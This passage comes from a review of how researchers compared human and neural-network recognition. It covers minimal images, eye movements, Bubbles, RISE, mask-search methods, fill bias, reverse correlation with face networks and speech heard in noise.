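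When people recognise a fragment, their brain activity resembles the response to a full picture. In *Minimal Recognizable Configurations Elicit Category-selective Responses in Higher Order Visual Cortex*, Holzinger, Ullman and colleagues (2019) used brain imaging and found that minimal images activate areas specialised for the category shown, such as the face areas for a piece of a face.

### Whether people need to move their eyes

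People might also use the extra seconds to look around. Benoni and colleagues thought this unlikely, because their fragments were only three degrees of visual angle across and lay in the centre of vision, where people can see everything sharply without moving their eyes. Gruber and colleagues used fragments of the same size but came to a different conclusion.

Two small pilot experiments prevented normal scanning. Five people viewed minimal images that moved with their gaze, so each image stayed in nearly the same place on the retina. Another five kept their eyes on a cross in the middle of each image. The two groups recognised 30% and 32% of the images, compared with 80% for people who could look freely. This difference of about 50 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance, even with groups of five.

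It could still have causes other than the loss of useful eye movements. A picture that stays in one place on the retina tends to fade from view. A cross in the middle of a fragment only about 15 samples wide also hides some of it, and recolouring four pixels can be enough to halve recognition. The students tested by Benoni and colleagues were also told to look at a cross on the screen, yet they recognised 59% after two seconds. But the equipment was a screen, a keyboard and a chinrest, with nothing to check where the students were looking, so they may have scanned the pictures anyway.

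In their main experiment, Gruber and colleagues tracked the eyes of 20 people who were free to move them. Eyes jump from one place to another and drift slowly between jumps. People's eyes jumped equally often whether or not they recognised a fragment, but drifted faster when they failed. Drift matters because cells in the retina respond strongly to change, and a drifting eye turns a fixed edge into a changing signal.

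The researchers then simulated the retina's response to each picture as the viewer's eye moved over it. A simple classifier predicted with 81% accuracy whether the person had recognised the fragment, using the simulated response during the fourth pause between eye jumps, about two and a half seconds into the trial. Accuracy was at chance when the classifier used eye speed alone. It was also at chance when one trial's eye movements were combined with another trial's picture, which suggests that the match between the movement and the image matters.

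The 81% accuracy is the best result from several pauses and several ways of describing the activity. Accuracy was above chance for the first, fourth, sixth and seventh pauses but not for the second, third or fifth, and another way of describing the same activity gave at most 61%. The analysis also cannot show whether the eye movements came before recognition or after it, since a person who recognises a horse may start to look at the fragment differently. The pilots are better evidence that eye movements help recognition, while the classifier result is a promising but fragile explanation of how they help.

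The two explanations for the delay are compatible. Benoni and colleagues argued mainly against a role for large eye movements that bring new parts of a scene into sharp view, while Gruber and colleagues studied small movements within a region that is already sharp. A viewer could use each small movement to check for an expected ear or tie knot.

### People with seconds to look, and networks with one pass

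The networks tested in 2016 processed each picture in a single forward pass, from the pixels through the layers to the category scores, without returning to an earlier layer. They performed the same number of steps for a fragment as for a clear photograph, and more viewing time could not change their answers. The human viewers had unlimited time, so they could guess what the object was, look for its parts, move their eyes and start again.

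Viewing time matters for the conclusion that people use "features and processes" that the models lack. If people recognise fragments because they have learned better features, their advantage should appear even in a brief display. But when students saw the minimal images for 200 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled picture, they recognised only 18% of them. The human recognition gap for these fragments at that viewing time therefore cannot exceed 0.18, even if nobody recognises any of the reduced versions.

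That limit is close to the models' gap of 0.14, but the two gaps are small for different reasons. People recognised hardly anything, whereas the 19-layer network, at a threshold matched to people with unlimited time, accepted many of the reduced versions too. A new search with brief displays would end at larger fragments, and people might also show a steep drop there. Even a brief display doesn't limit a person to a single forward pass, because signals from the frontal lobe can begin to return within about a tenth of a second.

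The timing results are therefore stronger evidence that people and networks use different processes than that they use different features. Ben-Yosef and colleagues thought that networks with memory and feedback connections might cope better with fragments. People recognise most whole objects too quickly to need several seconds of checking, so a network could fail on minimal images and still use fairly similar information to people when recognising an ordinary photograph.

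## 2014 to 2019: random masks and smallest regions as explanations of networks

The networks of the 2010s labelled ordinary photographs well, but it was hard to tell what in a photograph had led a network to its answer. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus slid a blank patch across a picture and recorded how far the network's confidence fell at each position. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this method covers each region only while the rest of the picture is visible. As in the four-region example, such a test misses redundant features.

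Later methods either averaged over random masks, as Bubbles does, or looked for the smallest region that keeps the network's answer the same, much like the search for minimal images.

### The formulas for Bubbles and RISE

For *RISE*, Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask from a 7 by 7 grid. They switch each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarge the grid smoothly until it is slightly bigger than the picture, and crop it at a random offset. They then multiply the picture by the mask and record the network's confidence in one category.

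Let $W_{t,i}$ be the value of mask $t$ at point $i$. In a Bubbles experiment, let $r_t$ be 1 if the observer was right on trial $t$ and 0 otherwise. In *RISE*, let $f_t$ be the network's confidence and $N$ the number of masks. The two maps are

$$B_i = \frac{\sum_t r_t W_{t,i}}{\sum_t W_{t,i}}, \qquad S_i = \frac{\sum_t f_t W_{t,i}}{N\,E[W_i]}.$$

Bubbles and *RISE* both add up the masks, weighted by the outcome, and divide by how much each point was visible. The outcome $r_t$ is right or wrong in Bubbles, while in *RISE* it is the network's confidence, a number between 0 and 1. If a person saw the same fragment many times, however, $r_t$ would average out to the proportion of those trials they got right. A Bubbles image therefore estimates what *RISE* would compute if it used the person's chance of a right answer in place of the network's confidence.

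The denominators differ slightly, because Bubbles uses the actual sum of the masks and *RISE* uses the expected sum. Murray and Gold noted that dividing by the actual sum corrects for points that happened to be visible more often than others. This correction can matter for a confident network. Suppose 4,000 masks each show a point half the time, and the network's confidence averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The number of masks that show the point has a chance variation of about 32, or 1.6% of the expected 2,000. Without the correction, this produces an error of about 0.014 in the point's score, while the variation in confidence produces an error of only about 0.004. The smooth masks of *RISE* vary less, so the error is smaller in practice, but the Bubbles denominator would remove most of it without requiring more masks.

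### What the map shows when the score is linear

As with Bubbles, a linear model shows what such a map can and cannot recover. Suppose the network's score is a constant plus the sum of every pixel value $x_j$ multiplied by a weight $w_j$. Where the mask hides a pixel, the network receives a fill value $r_j$ instead. The score of a masked picture is then

$$f = f_0 + \sum_j W_j\, w_j (x_j - r_j),$$

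where $f_0$ is the score of a picture that contains only fill. If every point is visible for the same average share $p$ of the time, then $E[W_i W_j] = p^2 + \mathrm{Cov}(W_i, W_j)$. Putting this into the formula for the map gives

$$S_i = \bar f + \frac{1}{p} \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(W_i, W_j)\; w_j (x_j - r_j).$$

The constant $\bar f$ is the average score over all masks. The rest is the weight times the difference between the pixel and the fill, blurred by the covariance of the masks. This covariance measures how strongly two points tend to be visible together. *RISE* multiplies the picture by the mask, so its fill value is zero and the product is weight times pixel value. If the masks showed each point independently, the covariance between different points would be zero and there would be no blur.

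Murray and Gold's 2004 result had the same form, with the template multiplied by the difference between the two signals and blurred twice by the shape of a hole. In *RISE*, the fill takes the place of the second signal. The new derivation needs fewer assumptions because it uses a graded linear score, which has no criterion. Murray and Gold's observer compared a total with a criterion, so they had to assume that no single point mattered much and that the observer was unbiased.

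In the three-point example from 2004, Bubbles did not reveal the second point because its effect on accuracy cancelled when the experimenter pooled the two signals. *RISE* makes a separate map for each picture, so its map for the answer X on a picture of X would show that point. But a point where the picture equals the fill does not appear in the map, whatever its weight, just as the gaps between the discs of an illusory square do not appear in a Bubbles image.

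The fill can also change which points look important. For example, a linear classifier might give two points a weight of 1 each, in a picture where their values are 0.9 and 0.1 on a scale from black (0) to white (1).

| Fill | Contribution of the bright point | Contribution of the dark point |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| White (1) | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The classifier and the picture are the same in every row, but a black fill makes the bright point look nine times as important as the dark one, and a white fill does the reverse. *Feature salience* (2026) reports a related effect in real networks. Its experiments reversed the colour coding, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before, but two attribution methods were highly sensitive to the raw numbers. Neither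 method hides parts of the picture, but both use pixel values as a factor, as the linear formula does.

Most networks are far from linear. For such networks, if the masks show each point independently, the differences in a *RISE* map are proportional to the coefficients of the linear formula that best fits the network's confidence over all the masks. The map doesn't show how well that formula fits.

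### What changes when the observer is a network

| | Bubbles with faces (2001) | *RISE* (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures behind one map | a set of familiar faces | one photograph |
| Masked views analysed | 500 per student, 7,500 per group | 4,000 or 8,000 per photograph |
| Outcome of a trial | right or wrong | confidence in a chosen category |
| Share left visible | adjusted to keep accuracy near 75% | half, for every photograph |
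| Memory of earlier trials | yes | none |

An experimenter can't learn how a person recognises one unfamiliar photograph by showing them 8,000 fragments of it, because after one clear view they would know what the object is. A Bubbles image instead shows how people tell apart a set of pictures they already know. A network keeps no memory of earlier trials, does not tire, and usually gives exactly the same confidence for the same masked picture, so a *RISE* map can show how it responds to a single photograph.

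Graded confidence also reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose an observer's chance of being right averages 0.75 and varies from mask to mask with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance is 0.19 for a right-or-wrong outcome but only 0.04 for the underlying probability. An experimenter who could read the probability directly would need about a fifth as many trials for the same precision.

*RISE* measures a network's confidence in a category, so it can also map a wrong answer. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of several sheep in which a network partly recognised a cow. The map for "cow" was strongest on the one black sheep, perhaps because the network had seen few black sheep in training. A Bubbles image shows only which regions led to right answers, so an experimenter would have to sort the masks by answer to map a person's wrong answers.

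*RISE* is at a disadvantage because it has no staircase to reduce the visible share of the picture until the observer begins to make mistakes. Suppose a photograph contains five features, any one of which is enough for the network to recognise the object. If each feature is visible half the time, accuracy is 100% when a given feature is visible and 94% when it is hidden, because another is nearly always in view. If each were visible a tenth of the time, hiding one would lower accuracy from 100% to 34%. *RISE* always shows half the picture, so its maps may be weakest for the photographs a network recognises most easily.

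Petsiuk and colleagues also tested their maps much like the control experiment of 2001, in which people identified faces cut down to their diagnostic regions. They started with a heavily blurred picture, restored the pixels in order of their score, and measured how quickly the network's confidence rose. On one network, the area under this curve (maximum 1) averaged 0.73 for *RISE* and 0.66 for a sliding patch. Like the human control, this test can show that the top-scoring regions are enough, but not that they are all necessary.

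### Searching for the smallest region

Fong and Vedaldi described their search for the smallest sufficient region as a "preservation game". The search looks for a mask $m$ that minimises

$$\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f(x, m),$$

where $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the visible area, $f(x,m)$ is the network's confidence in the masked picture, and $\lambda$ sets how much confidence the search will give up to save area. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* removes that trade-off by fixing the area in advance. It tries six areas, from 5% to 80% of the picture, and requires the chosen mask to score at least as high as the full picture.

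A minimal image also contains barely enough to be recognized, but Ullman and colleagues had to find theirs by trial and error. A gradient search calculates, for every point of the mask at once, whether showing slightly more of the picture there would raise or lower the score. It then changes all the points a little in the better direction and repeats, 1,600 times per mask area in the 2019 method. People's answers provide no such gradient, because a wrong answer does not indicate which pixel would have helped.

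The two searches therefore return different kinds of region, since a crop is always one rectangle but a mask can keep several separate pieces. The human search also found many minimal images in one object, whereas a gradient search normally returns one mask per run. The thresholds differ too, because a region that must match the full picture's score resembles a fragment that people recognise as reliably as the whole photograph, and such a fragment would be larger than a minimal image.

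The 2019 paper also claims that no smaller mask can reach the same score, a stronger claim than the human search allows. It would follow if the paper's gradient search always found the best mask of each area, but such a search can stop at a mask that is only better than similar ones. The areas tested are also widely spaced, so a region reported as 20% of the picture might have been sufficient at 11%.

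A search for the highest-scoring mask can find one that scores higher than the whole picture. This happened with the best mask showing 15% of a photograph of a porcupine. Fong and Vedaldi found that an unrestricted search exploited quirks of the network. In one picture it drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it added sharp marks to the sky and left the object alone. They therefore required smooth masks that still worked when the picture shifted by a few pixels. Without such restrictions, a search may return pixels that a network can classify but people can't recognise.

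Fong and Vedaldi looked for the smallest area to blur that would stop a network from recognising an animal. In 3,558 photographs of 76 kinds of animal, the masks covered the eyes more than the feet, as one would expect of an observer who relies on faces. The masks were too smooth to separate an eye from the rest of a small head. Other masks were less expected. To stop a network from recognising chocolate sauce, the search blurred the spoon rather than the jar. Fong and Vedaldi found more spoons than jars in the training pictures for that category.

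### Redundant features and coarse masks

Redundancy affects these methods much as it affected the older ones. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) used a newer search for small sufficient regions on pictures with several copies of an object, such as a basket of strawberries. The masks kept one or a few strawberries and dropped the rest. Someone comparing such a mask with a map of human answers could easily conclude that the network had ignored the other strawberries.

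Two networks can also seem to rely on different evidence for this reason. Trędowicz and colleagues measured the overlap between masks for two networks of different designs, which is the area that both masks keep divided by the area that at least one keeps. The overlap was about 0.12, compared with 0.52 to 0.62 between repeated runs on the same network. They conclude that the networks do rely on different evidence. They may be right, but every run starts from the same uniform mask, so repeated runs could settle on the same region even when several are sufficient. The other network might be able to use that region too.

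The level of detail still depends on the masks. The cells in a *RISE* mask are about 35 pixels wide and fade smoothly into one another. By the linear formula, a single useful pixel would become a spot roughly 50 pixels wide at half its peak value, more than a fifth of the picture's width. Petsiuk and colleagues used such large cells because masking pixels independently can cause erratic changes in confidence and would require many more masks to sample so many combinations.

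### How networks respond to the fill

People who see a face through holes in a grey screen know that the screen is hiding something. A network that wasn't trained on such pictures treats the grey as part of the scene. Its weights don't change during the test, so it can't change strategy the way people apparently did with the fragments of squares. But the fill can still change its output, as Dabkowski and Gal warned, and later experiments have measured the size of this effect.

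The simplest way to check whether a fill is neutral is to hide the whole input and look at the network's output. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) does this with sound classifiers. When silence replaced the whole clip, two networks classified it as "silence", with scores of 0.61 and 0.33, and a third classified it as "music", with a score of 0.19. The paper concludes that no fill can be guaranteed to be neutral. "Silence" is a sensible label for a silent clip, but its score would still distort a map of any other category.

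With images, the effect can reverse a diagnosis. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied a network that detects tumours in brain scans. It correctly detected a tumour in a complete scan, but classified the scan as healthy when black patches covered irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. Sridhar and colleagues measure this bias by comparing how often the network gives each classification with and without masks, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. For example, a network that classifies 50% of complete scans and 80% of masked scans as healthy would score about 0.19.

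Some of that shift could be reasonable, because a mask that covers the tumour leaves a scan that looks healthy. But the bias remained when the researchers avoided the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be. It would also make a map misleading. If every black patch makes the network more likely to answer "healthy", uncovering any patch raises its confidence in "tumour", so the map would show even an empty corner of the scan as evidence of a tumour.

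Trędowicz and colleagues kept the visible region the same and changed the fill around it from grey to blur. The probability of the correct category rose from 0.34 to 0.93 in one comparison and from 0.26 to 1.00 in another. The comparison favours blur because the search that chose the regions had used a partly blurred background. Blur also preserves broad shapes and colours. The masks for preserving a category left less than 2% of the picture sharp on average, so much of the evidence for the category was probably in the blurred part. Trędowicz and colleagues accept that their regions are sufficient only together with the background used in the search.

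Researchers have tried several remedies:

- *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills the gaps with plausible content from an image generator. It replaces at most half the picture, because with larger gaps the generator often adds a new object.
- *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) tests a network that answers questions about pictures. It makes the network skip the hidden patches altogether, on the grounds that even black pixels carry information.
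- Sridhar and colleagues adjust the network's outputs with a linear correction, fitted so that the answers to masked pictures match the answers to complete ones.

Skipping the hidden parts comes closest to removing them, but experimenters can't make a person do this. Skipping may also introduce bias. Sridhar and colleagues found that some models with built-in support for missing data became more biased when they used it, though the clearest cases involved tables of medical measurements rather than pictures. The linear correction reduced the bias substantially, but the resulting map describes the corrected network, which may differ from the one people use.

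### Whether computer scientists knew of Bubbles

The reference lists suggest that computer scientists found these ideas independently. The *RISE* paper (33 references), the 2017 paper by Fong and Vedaldi (22) and its 2019 successor (34) do not cite work on Bubbles, reverse correlation with people, or minimal images. All three cite Zeiler and Fergus, whose sliding patch is a more likely starting point.

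Some computer vision researchers knew of Bubbles. In *BubbleView*, Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues (2017) credit Gosselin and Schyns with the original idea and describe 2013 work by Deng and colleagues, who let people choose which parts of a blurred picture to uncover. But both projects used bubbles to study human viewers. Reverse correlation was also known in research on networks. *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks* (2015) cites the face experiments of Dotsch and Todorov and a review of the method's use in neurophysiology.

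The reasoning in the papers also suggests independent discovery, although a missing citation cannot prove that an author had never heard of a method. Petsiuk and colleagues start by defining a pixel's importance as the expected confidence when that pixel is visible, and derive their sum from this definition. Fong and Vedaldi worked out for themselves that masking a linear classifier gives weight times pixel value, but their conclusion was the opposite of Murray and Gold's. They thought that the weights alone could not explain the classifier's answer to a particular picture, because the weights are the same for every picture. Murray and Gold wanted the weights because, apart from the criterion and the internal noise, they predict a linear observer's answers to every picture.

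## 2014 to 2021: people and networks tested with the same noise and masks

While some computer scientists were reinventing Bubbles, others knowingly applied methods from psychophysics to networks. Accuracy scores don't show whether a network that does a task as well as people do, or predicts their answers well, relies on the same evidence. These experiments address that question, some more directly than others, because some had only human observers and some had only networks.

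### Noise drawn in a network's features

Averaging noise can show what people expect a car to look like, but random pixels almost never resemble a car. In *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014) therefore randomized features instead of pixels. Features are measurements that a program makes of a picture. The researchers used two kinds: hand-designed features that record the directions of edges, and the activity in the last convolutional layer of a network trained on ImageNet. They drew 150,000 random sets of feature values, and an algorithm turned each into a picture with roughly those features. Online workers then judged whether each picture showed, for example, a car. The template was the difference between the average features for "yes" and "no" answers, much as in the earlier experiment with the letter S.

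None of the pictures was made from an image of a car, but the car template, when turned back into a picture, showed a vehicle-like shape on a dark road under a lighter sky. The templates also varied between groups of people. Workers in India who looked for a sports ball produced a red one, the colour of a cricket ball, and workers in the United States produced an orange or brown one.

The algorithm adds some structure of its own to its pictures, so a template could be recognisable partly because of the algorithm and not just because of the workers. A better test is whether the templates can find objects in real photographs. On a scale where a perfect classifier scores 100, the television template from the network's features scored 23.8, against 2.6 for chance, but the bottle template scored only 6.0, against 4.5. The fire hydrant template scored 5.9, against 0.3, although the network had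 never learned that category. That template tended to pick out red things, often people in red clothes.

The observers in this experiment were people. The results show that a network's features can express part of what people look for, but they don't show that the network gives those features the same weight when it recognises a car.

### Noise shown to the network

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, used neural networks as the observers. They first trained small networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 7, and computed classification images from about 10 million noisy digits. A person classifying one digit a second would need nearly four months without a break to get through that many, while a graphics processor can classify a million small images in a couple of minutes.

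Most of those trials were probably unnecessary. In a second experiment, a network that chose among all ten digits classified a million images of pure noise, and Borji and Lin averaged the noise separately for each answer. The averages had begun to look like digits after only 10,000 images, and by the end those for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise.

Borji and Lin also made maps for logistic regression, a much simpler model that gives each pixel a fixed weight for each digit. Logistic regression classified 92.5% of real test digits correctly, compared with 99.2% for the network, but its maps did not look like digits. They suggested that networks of this type may therefore extract features in the same way as human vision. They then used each set of maps as templates, giving each test digit the label of the map it matched best.

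| Template | Test digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10% |
| Average noise from the network | 25.8% |
| Average noise from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average of the real training digits | 63.1% |
| The weights of logistic regression | 83.8% |

These figures weaken the suggestion, because the maps that look less like digits work almost twice as well. A map's resemblance to a digit is a poor guide to how much useful evidence it contains, and Borji and Lin collected no human maps for comparison. The gap between 99.2% and 25.8% also suggests that the maps miss most of what the network does, as expected of a strongly nonlinear observer. The network had also learned from nothing like pure noise, and it classified most of the noise images as an 8.

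The method did worse with photographs. For small colour photographs in ten categories, the maps did not resemble the objects, although they classified 23.7% of the photographs correctly when used as templates. For the thousand categories of ImageNet, the best accuracy was 0.18%, compared with 0.1% for chance. In that test, the network assigned no noise images to 564 of the categories.

Another experiment is more convincing because Borji and Lin planted the misleading feature themselves. They put a small x in the top-left corner of half the zeros in a training set and relabelled those zeros as ones. The trained network classified ordinary digits almost perfectly, but when every zero in the test set had an x in the corner, it classified them as ones. The classification images showed a strong spot where the x had been. Two networks can therefore score equally well on a standard test even though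 one relies on a feature the other ignores, and testing with noise can reveal the difference if the feature stays in one place.

### Objects seen through holes

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) gave people and networks the same masked pictures. They used 325 objects from five categories (animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles) and made 40 versions of each, with different random parts visible through bubbles. Twenty-one people saw the pictures for 25 to 150 milliseconds and chose a category, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% of the time when about 10% was visible.

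The main network was AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012. Tang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on AlexNet's features for whole objects, then tested it on partial ones. It was about as accurate as people on whole objects, but clearly worse when less than 40% of the object was visible. Several deeper networks also did worse than people on partial objects, and further training of AlexNet on the whole objects did not help.

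People have a lifetime of experience with partly hidden objects, which could explain their advantage. To test this, Tang and colleagues showed people unfamiliar shapes that they had never seen partly hidden. People still coped well with the missing parts, and AlexNet again did worse. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) reviews similar results from that period, in which noise, blur and hidden parts usually hurt networks more than people. Training a network on degraded pictures helped only with the kind of damage it had been trained on.

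People's advantage depended on time. When a noise pattern followed the picture quickly, their accuracy on partial objects fell sharply, while whole objects suffered only at the shortest delays. Tang and colleagues therefore suspected that people complete the picture using recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the same layer or an earlier one. They added such connections to one of AlexNet's last layers. If $h_t$ is the layer's activity at step $t$, the update is

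$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1}),$$

where $W$ holds the strengths of the connections and $f$ keeps each value within fixed limits. The researchers set $W$ so that the activity for each whole object was stable, meaning that the update left it unchanged. Activity from a partial object tends to move towards one of these stable patterns over many steps, much as a damaged memory might be repaired.

The recurrent version was right on 57% of the partial pictures, significantly more than the same layer without the recurrent connections. With more steps, the objects it got wrong also became more like the ones people got wrong, although people remained much better with faces. Feeding in the noise pattern after two steps reduced its accuracy to 37%, compared with 58% after 256 steps. The noise pattern had a similar effect on people.

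These results make recurrence a plausible explanation but don't show that it is necessary. As Tang and colleagues point out, a fixed number of recurrent steps can be rewritten as extra layers in an ordinary network. Their model also stored a pattern for each whole object, so its task was a little like that of the epilepsy patients who recognised reduced fragments after seeing the full pictures.

Tang and colleagues used the holes only to make recognition harder. They compared accuracy at different levels of visibility and did not make Bubbles images, so their experiment can't show whether people and networks relied on the same parts of the objects. Even if a network was less accurate on the same objects as people were, it could be using different parts of them.

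### Bubbles and noise on a network trained on faces

Xu, Garrod and colleagues (2018), including Bubbles co-inventor Schyns, applied Bubbles to a neural network in *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*. They generated 25 million pictures of 2,000 artificial people, varying age, expression, angle and lighting, and trained a ten-layer network to identify them. It identified 99% of new pictures correctly. When they limited the angles from which the network saw each person during training, its accuracy at new angles fell, much as people's does.

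Despite this similar pattern of errors, the network used different levels of detail from people. The researchers split the faces into five bands of spatial frequency, as Bonnar and colleagues had done. Removing the finest band left accuracy at 97%, but removing the finest two reduced it to 16%. The network needed several bands at once and depended increasingly on the coarser ones, whereas people rely mostly on a fairly narrow middle range.

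For the Bubbles test, the researchers used ten numbers of holes, from 200 to 2,000, with 12,000 trials for each. They scored each pixel by mutual information, which measures how well the pixel's visibility predicts whether the answer is right. For example, if a pixel is visible in half the trials, and accuracy is 85% when it is visible and 65% when it is hidden, the mutual information is about 0.04 bits. It would be the same if the two accuracies were swapped, so a high score alone doesn't show whether seeing the pixel raises or lowers accuracy.

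The network used details of the eyebrows and nose in the second-finest band, the centre of the face in the next band, and broad information from the whole face in the two coarsest. Xu and colleagues found that this partly overlapped with earlier maps from people, who rely heavily on the eyes and mouth, but the comparison is loose because they tested no people on these faces. The broad maps in the coarse bands may also result partly from wide holes, and the same doubt applies to the "holistic" map of 2001.

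Later that year, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, used noise to separate the evidence in a face's shape from the evidence in its surface colouring, which they call texture. A mask always hides both together. The faces came from a three-dimensional model, so the researchers could randomly vary either one while keeping the other fixed. They made 10,000 variations of each kind for two of the artificial people.

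The network identified every face whose shape had changed, but its accuracy fell by about 55% when the texture changed. Even with shape noise five times as strong as the variation that normally distinguishes one person from another, it still gave the original name to 97% of the distorted versions of one face and 94% of those of the other. Many of these faces looked grotesque. According to earlier research that the paper cites, people see a different person when a face's shape changes, but usually not when its texture does.

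A test set of undistorted faces could not have revealed this, because each person's shape and texture always appeared together. Texture was enough to identify everyone, so the network could learn to do so without relying much on shape. This result may not hold for other networks. Strehle and Tong (2025), in *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, describe the evidence as mixed. Their study, which also used faces from a three-dimensional model, found a network that gives shape a human-like weight.

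### Networks that predict people's choices

*Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu et al., 2021) used generated faces to test people and networks together. Fourteen people judged how closely random faces resembled four colleagues from their institute. On each trial, a participant saw six faces, picked the one most like a named colleague, and rated the resemblance from 1 to 6. Each participant completed 1,800 trials per colleague.

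The researchers trained five networks, all with the same basic design, to do different tasks with about three million generated faces. Three learned to recognise or group identities, and one of these also learned properties such as age and expression. The other two were autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. One, the view-invariant autoencoder, had to rebuild the face as seen from the front, whatever the angle of the original.

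Daube and colleagues then used linear regression to predict each person's ratings from each network's compressed description of the faces. They also predicted the ratings from the true shape of each face, from its texture, and from a simple summary of the pixels made without a network. The view-invariant autoencoder predicted the ratings best, closely followed by the ordinary autoencoder. Shape predicted them about as well as the autoencoders did, but texture could not predict them. The better a network's predictions were, the more they overlapped with the predictions from shape on the same trials.

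The pixel summary predicted people's judgements of faces almost as well as the autoencoders did, so Daube's team tested the models on new kinds of picture. Twelve other people identified the four colleagues from faces turned 30 degrees to either side, aged to 80, or changed to the opposite sex. The team had also exaggerated either the features the first group had used or the remaining features.

The pixel summary did not match people's answers when the faces turned. The view-invariant autoencoder matched the answers best overall, although the pixel summary did slightly better on the aged faces. So two models can predict people's answers almost equally well on one set of pictures while relying on information that behaves differently in another set.

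Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argued that a good model should help explain how people arrive at their answers as well as predict them. They concluded that the networks of the time were promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects.

Daube and colleagues also used reverse correlation to reconstruct the face each person seemed to have in mind for a colleague, and to reconstruct an equivalent face from each model. The view-invariant autoencoder's faces were the most like people's. But the regression had already fitted the network's features to each person's ratings, which produced some of the resemblance. The result shows that the network's features contain the shape information people use, but not whether the network relies on that information for its own task. Xu and colleagues had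 tested that more directly by distorting the faces and recording the network's answers.

People also differed from one another. The best models predicted a participant's ratings better than other participants' ratings did, so a single set of "human" features would have been a poor standard for this task.

More recent work suggests that the training pictures matter as well as the training goal. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compares how closely networks match people's judgements of face similarity. In one comparison, an autoencoder trained on photographs did about as well as a network trained to recover the settings behind a generated face. An autoencoder trained on generated faces did worst of the six networks.

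### Speech heard through gaps in noise

Researchers can also apply Bubbles to sound, by playing a sentence in loud noise and quietening the noise at random times and frequencies. In *Directly Comparing the Listening Strategies of Humans and Machines*, Mandel (2016) used this "bubble noise" to compare people with a speech recogniser. Trinh and Mandel (2021), in a paper with the same title, extended the experiment to recognisers that use neural networks.

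Four listeners heard eight similar sentences, such as "Bin red in E two again", and chose the one they thought they had heard. Without gaps, the noise made the speech unintelligible. A staircase procedure adjusted the number of gaps to keep accuracy near 56%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and settled at 18 to 24 gaps per sentence. Trinh and Mandel calculated how strongly the depth of the gap at each time and frequency correlated with a right answer. They did not correct for the number of points tested, so small isolated patches in their maps may be due to chance.

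The recognisers reached about 50% correct only with much weaker noise. For the network that chose among the same eight sentences, the noise was 15 decibels weaker relative to the speech, a factor of about 32 in power. Trinh and Mandel also had to penalise some sentences so that the recognisers chose all eight about equally often, which is like adjusting an observer's criterion.

| Observer | Where hearing the speech helped |
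|---|---|
| People | the sounds that begin "white" and "red", the burst at the start of "two", the first "s" of "six" |
| Older statistical recogniser | mostly places where the speech has little energy |
| Neural network recogniser | some of the same high-energy places as people, but not certain changes from silence to loud speech |

The older recogniser seems to have matched the overall spectrum of speech and noise together, whereas people used the gaps to pick out individual speech sounds. The network came closer to people, but it did not use the sudden onset above 3,000 Hz that helped them recognise "two".

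Accuracy was only roughly equal, with people choosing the right sentence in 64% of their trials and the network in 48%. A larger problem is that researchers cannot match both accuracy and noise when one observer copes with noise much better than the other. Trinh and Mandel matched accuracy, so some of the difference between the maps could come from the network's milder noise. However, the older recogniser was also tested with milder noise than people were, and its map resembled theirs much less than the network's did, so the noise level alone doesn't explain the pattern.

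The choice of sentences affected the maps too. Only one of the eight sentences contained "green", so anyone who heard that word could work out the rest. People's maps for the other words in that sentence centred on "green". When the researchers let the network choose among 64,000 sentences instead of eight, its maps changed and included some places that made little sense, such as a region near "bin" for recognising "six". A fair comparison therefore has to give people and networks the same alternatives.

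Some speech recognisers have since become more accurate than people in noise. The University of Zurich reports that OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 significantly outperformed native English listeners in most of the conditions that Chodroff and Patman tested. Higher accuracy doesn't show which parts of the speech Whisper uses. Other recent experiments compare the errors that people and networks make. According to UMD Linguistics, Rodriguez and colleagues used two newer speech networks in 2026 to repeat a classic study of how noise makes people confuse speech sounds. Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) trained a network to follow one talker among several, and it tended to fail in the same conditions as people. Shared patterns of errors are stronger evidence of similarity than equal accuracy, but as with Tang's objects, they don't show which parts of the input the answers depend on.

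People and machines can also give different answers even when both detect some of the same information. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied synthetic commands that speech recognisers identify correctly but that people reportedly hear as meaningless noise. In earlier tests, people could not write down what they heard. With easier tasks, they could tell the commands from closely matched non-speech sounds, complete familiar phrases that began in this synthetic speech, and even solve simple arithmetic problems spoken in it.

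## 2019 to 2021: minimal images chosen by networks, and the recognition gap measured again

The models of 2016 had a recognition gap of only 0.14 on fragments selected according to people's answers. To test whether networks lose recognition abruptly on other fragments, researchers selected fragments according to the networks' outputs instead.

### Classifying every square in a photograph

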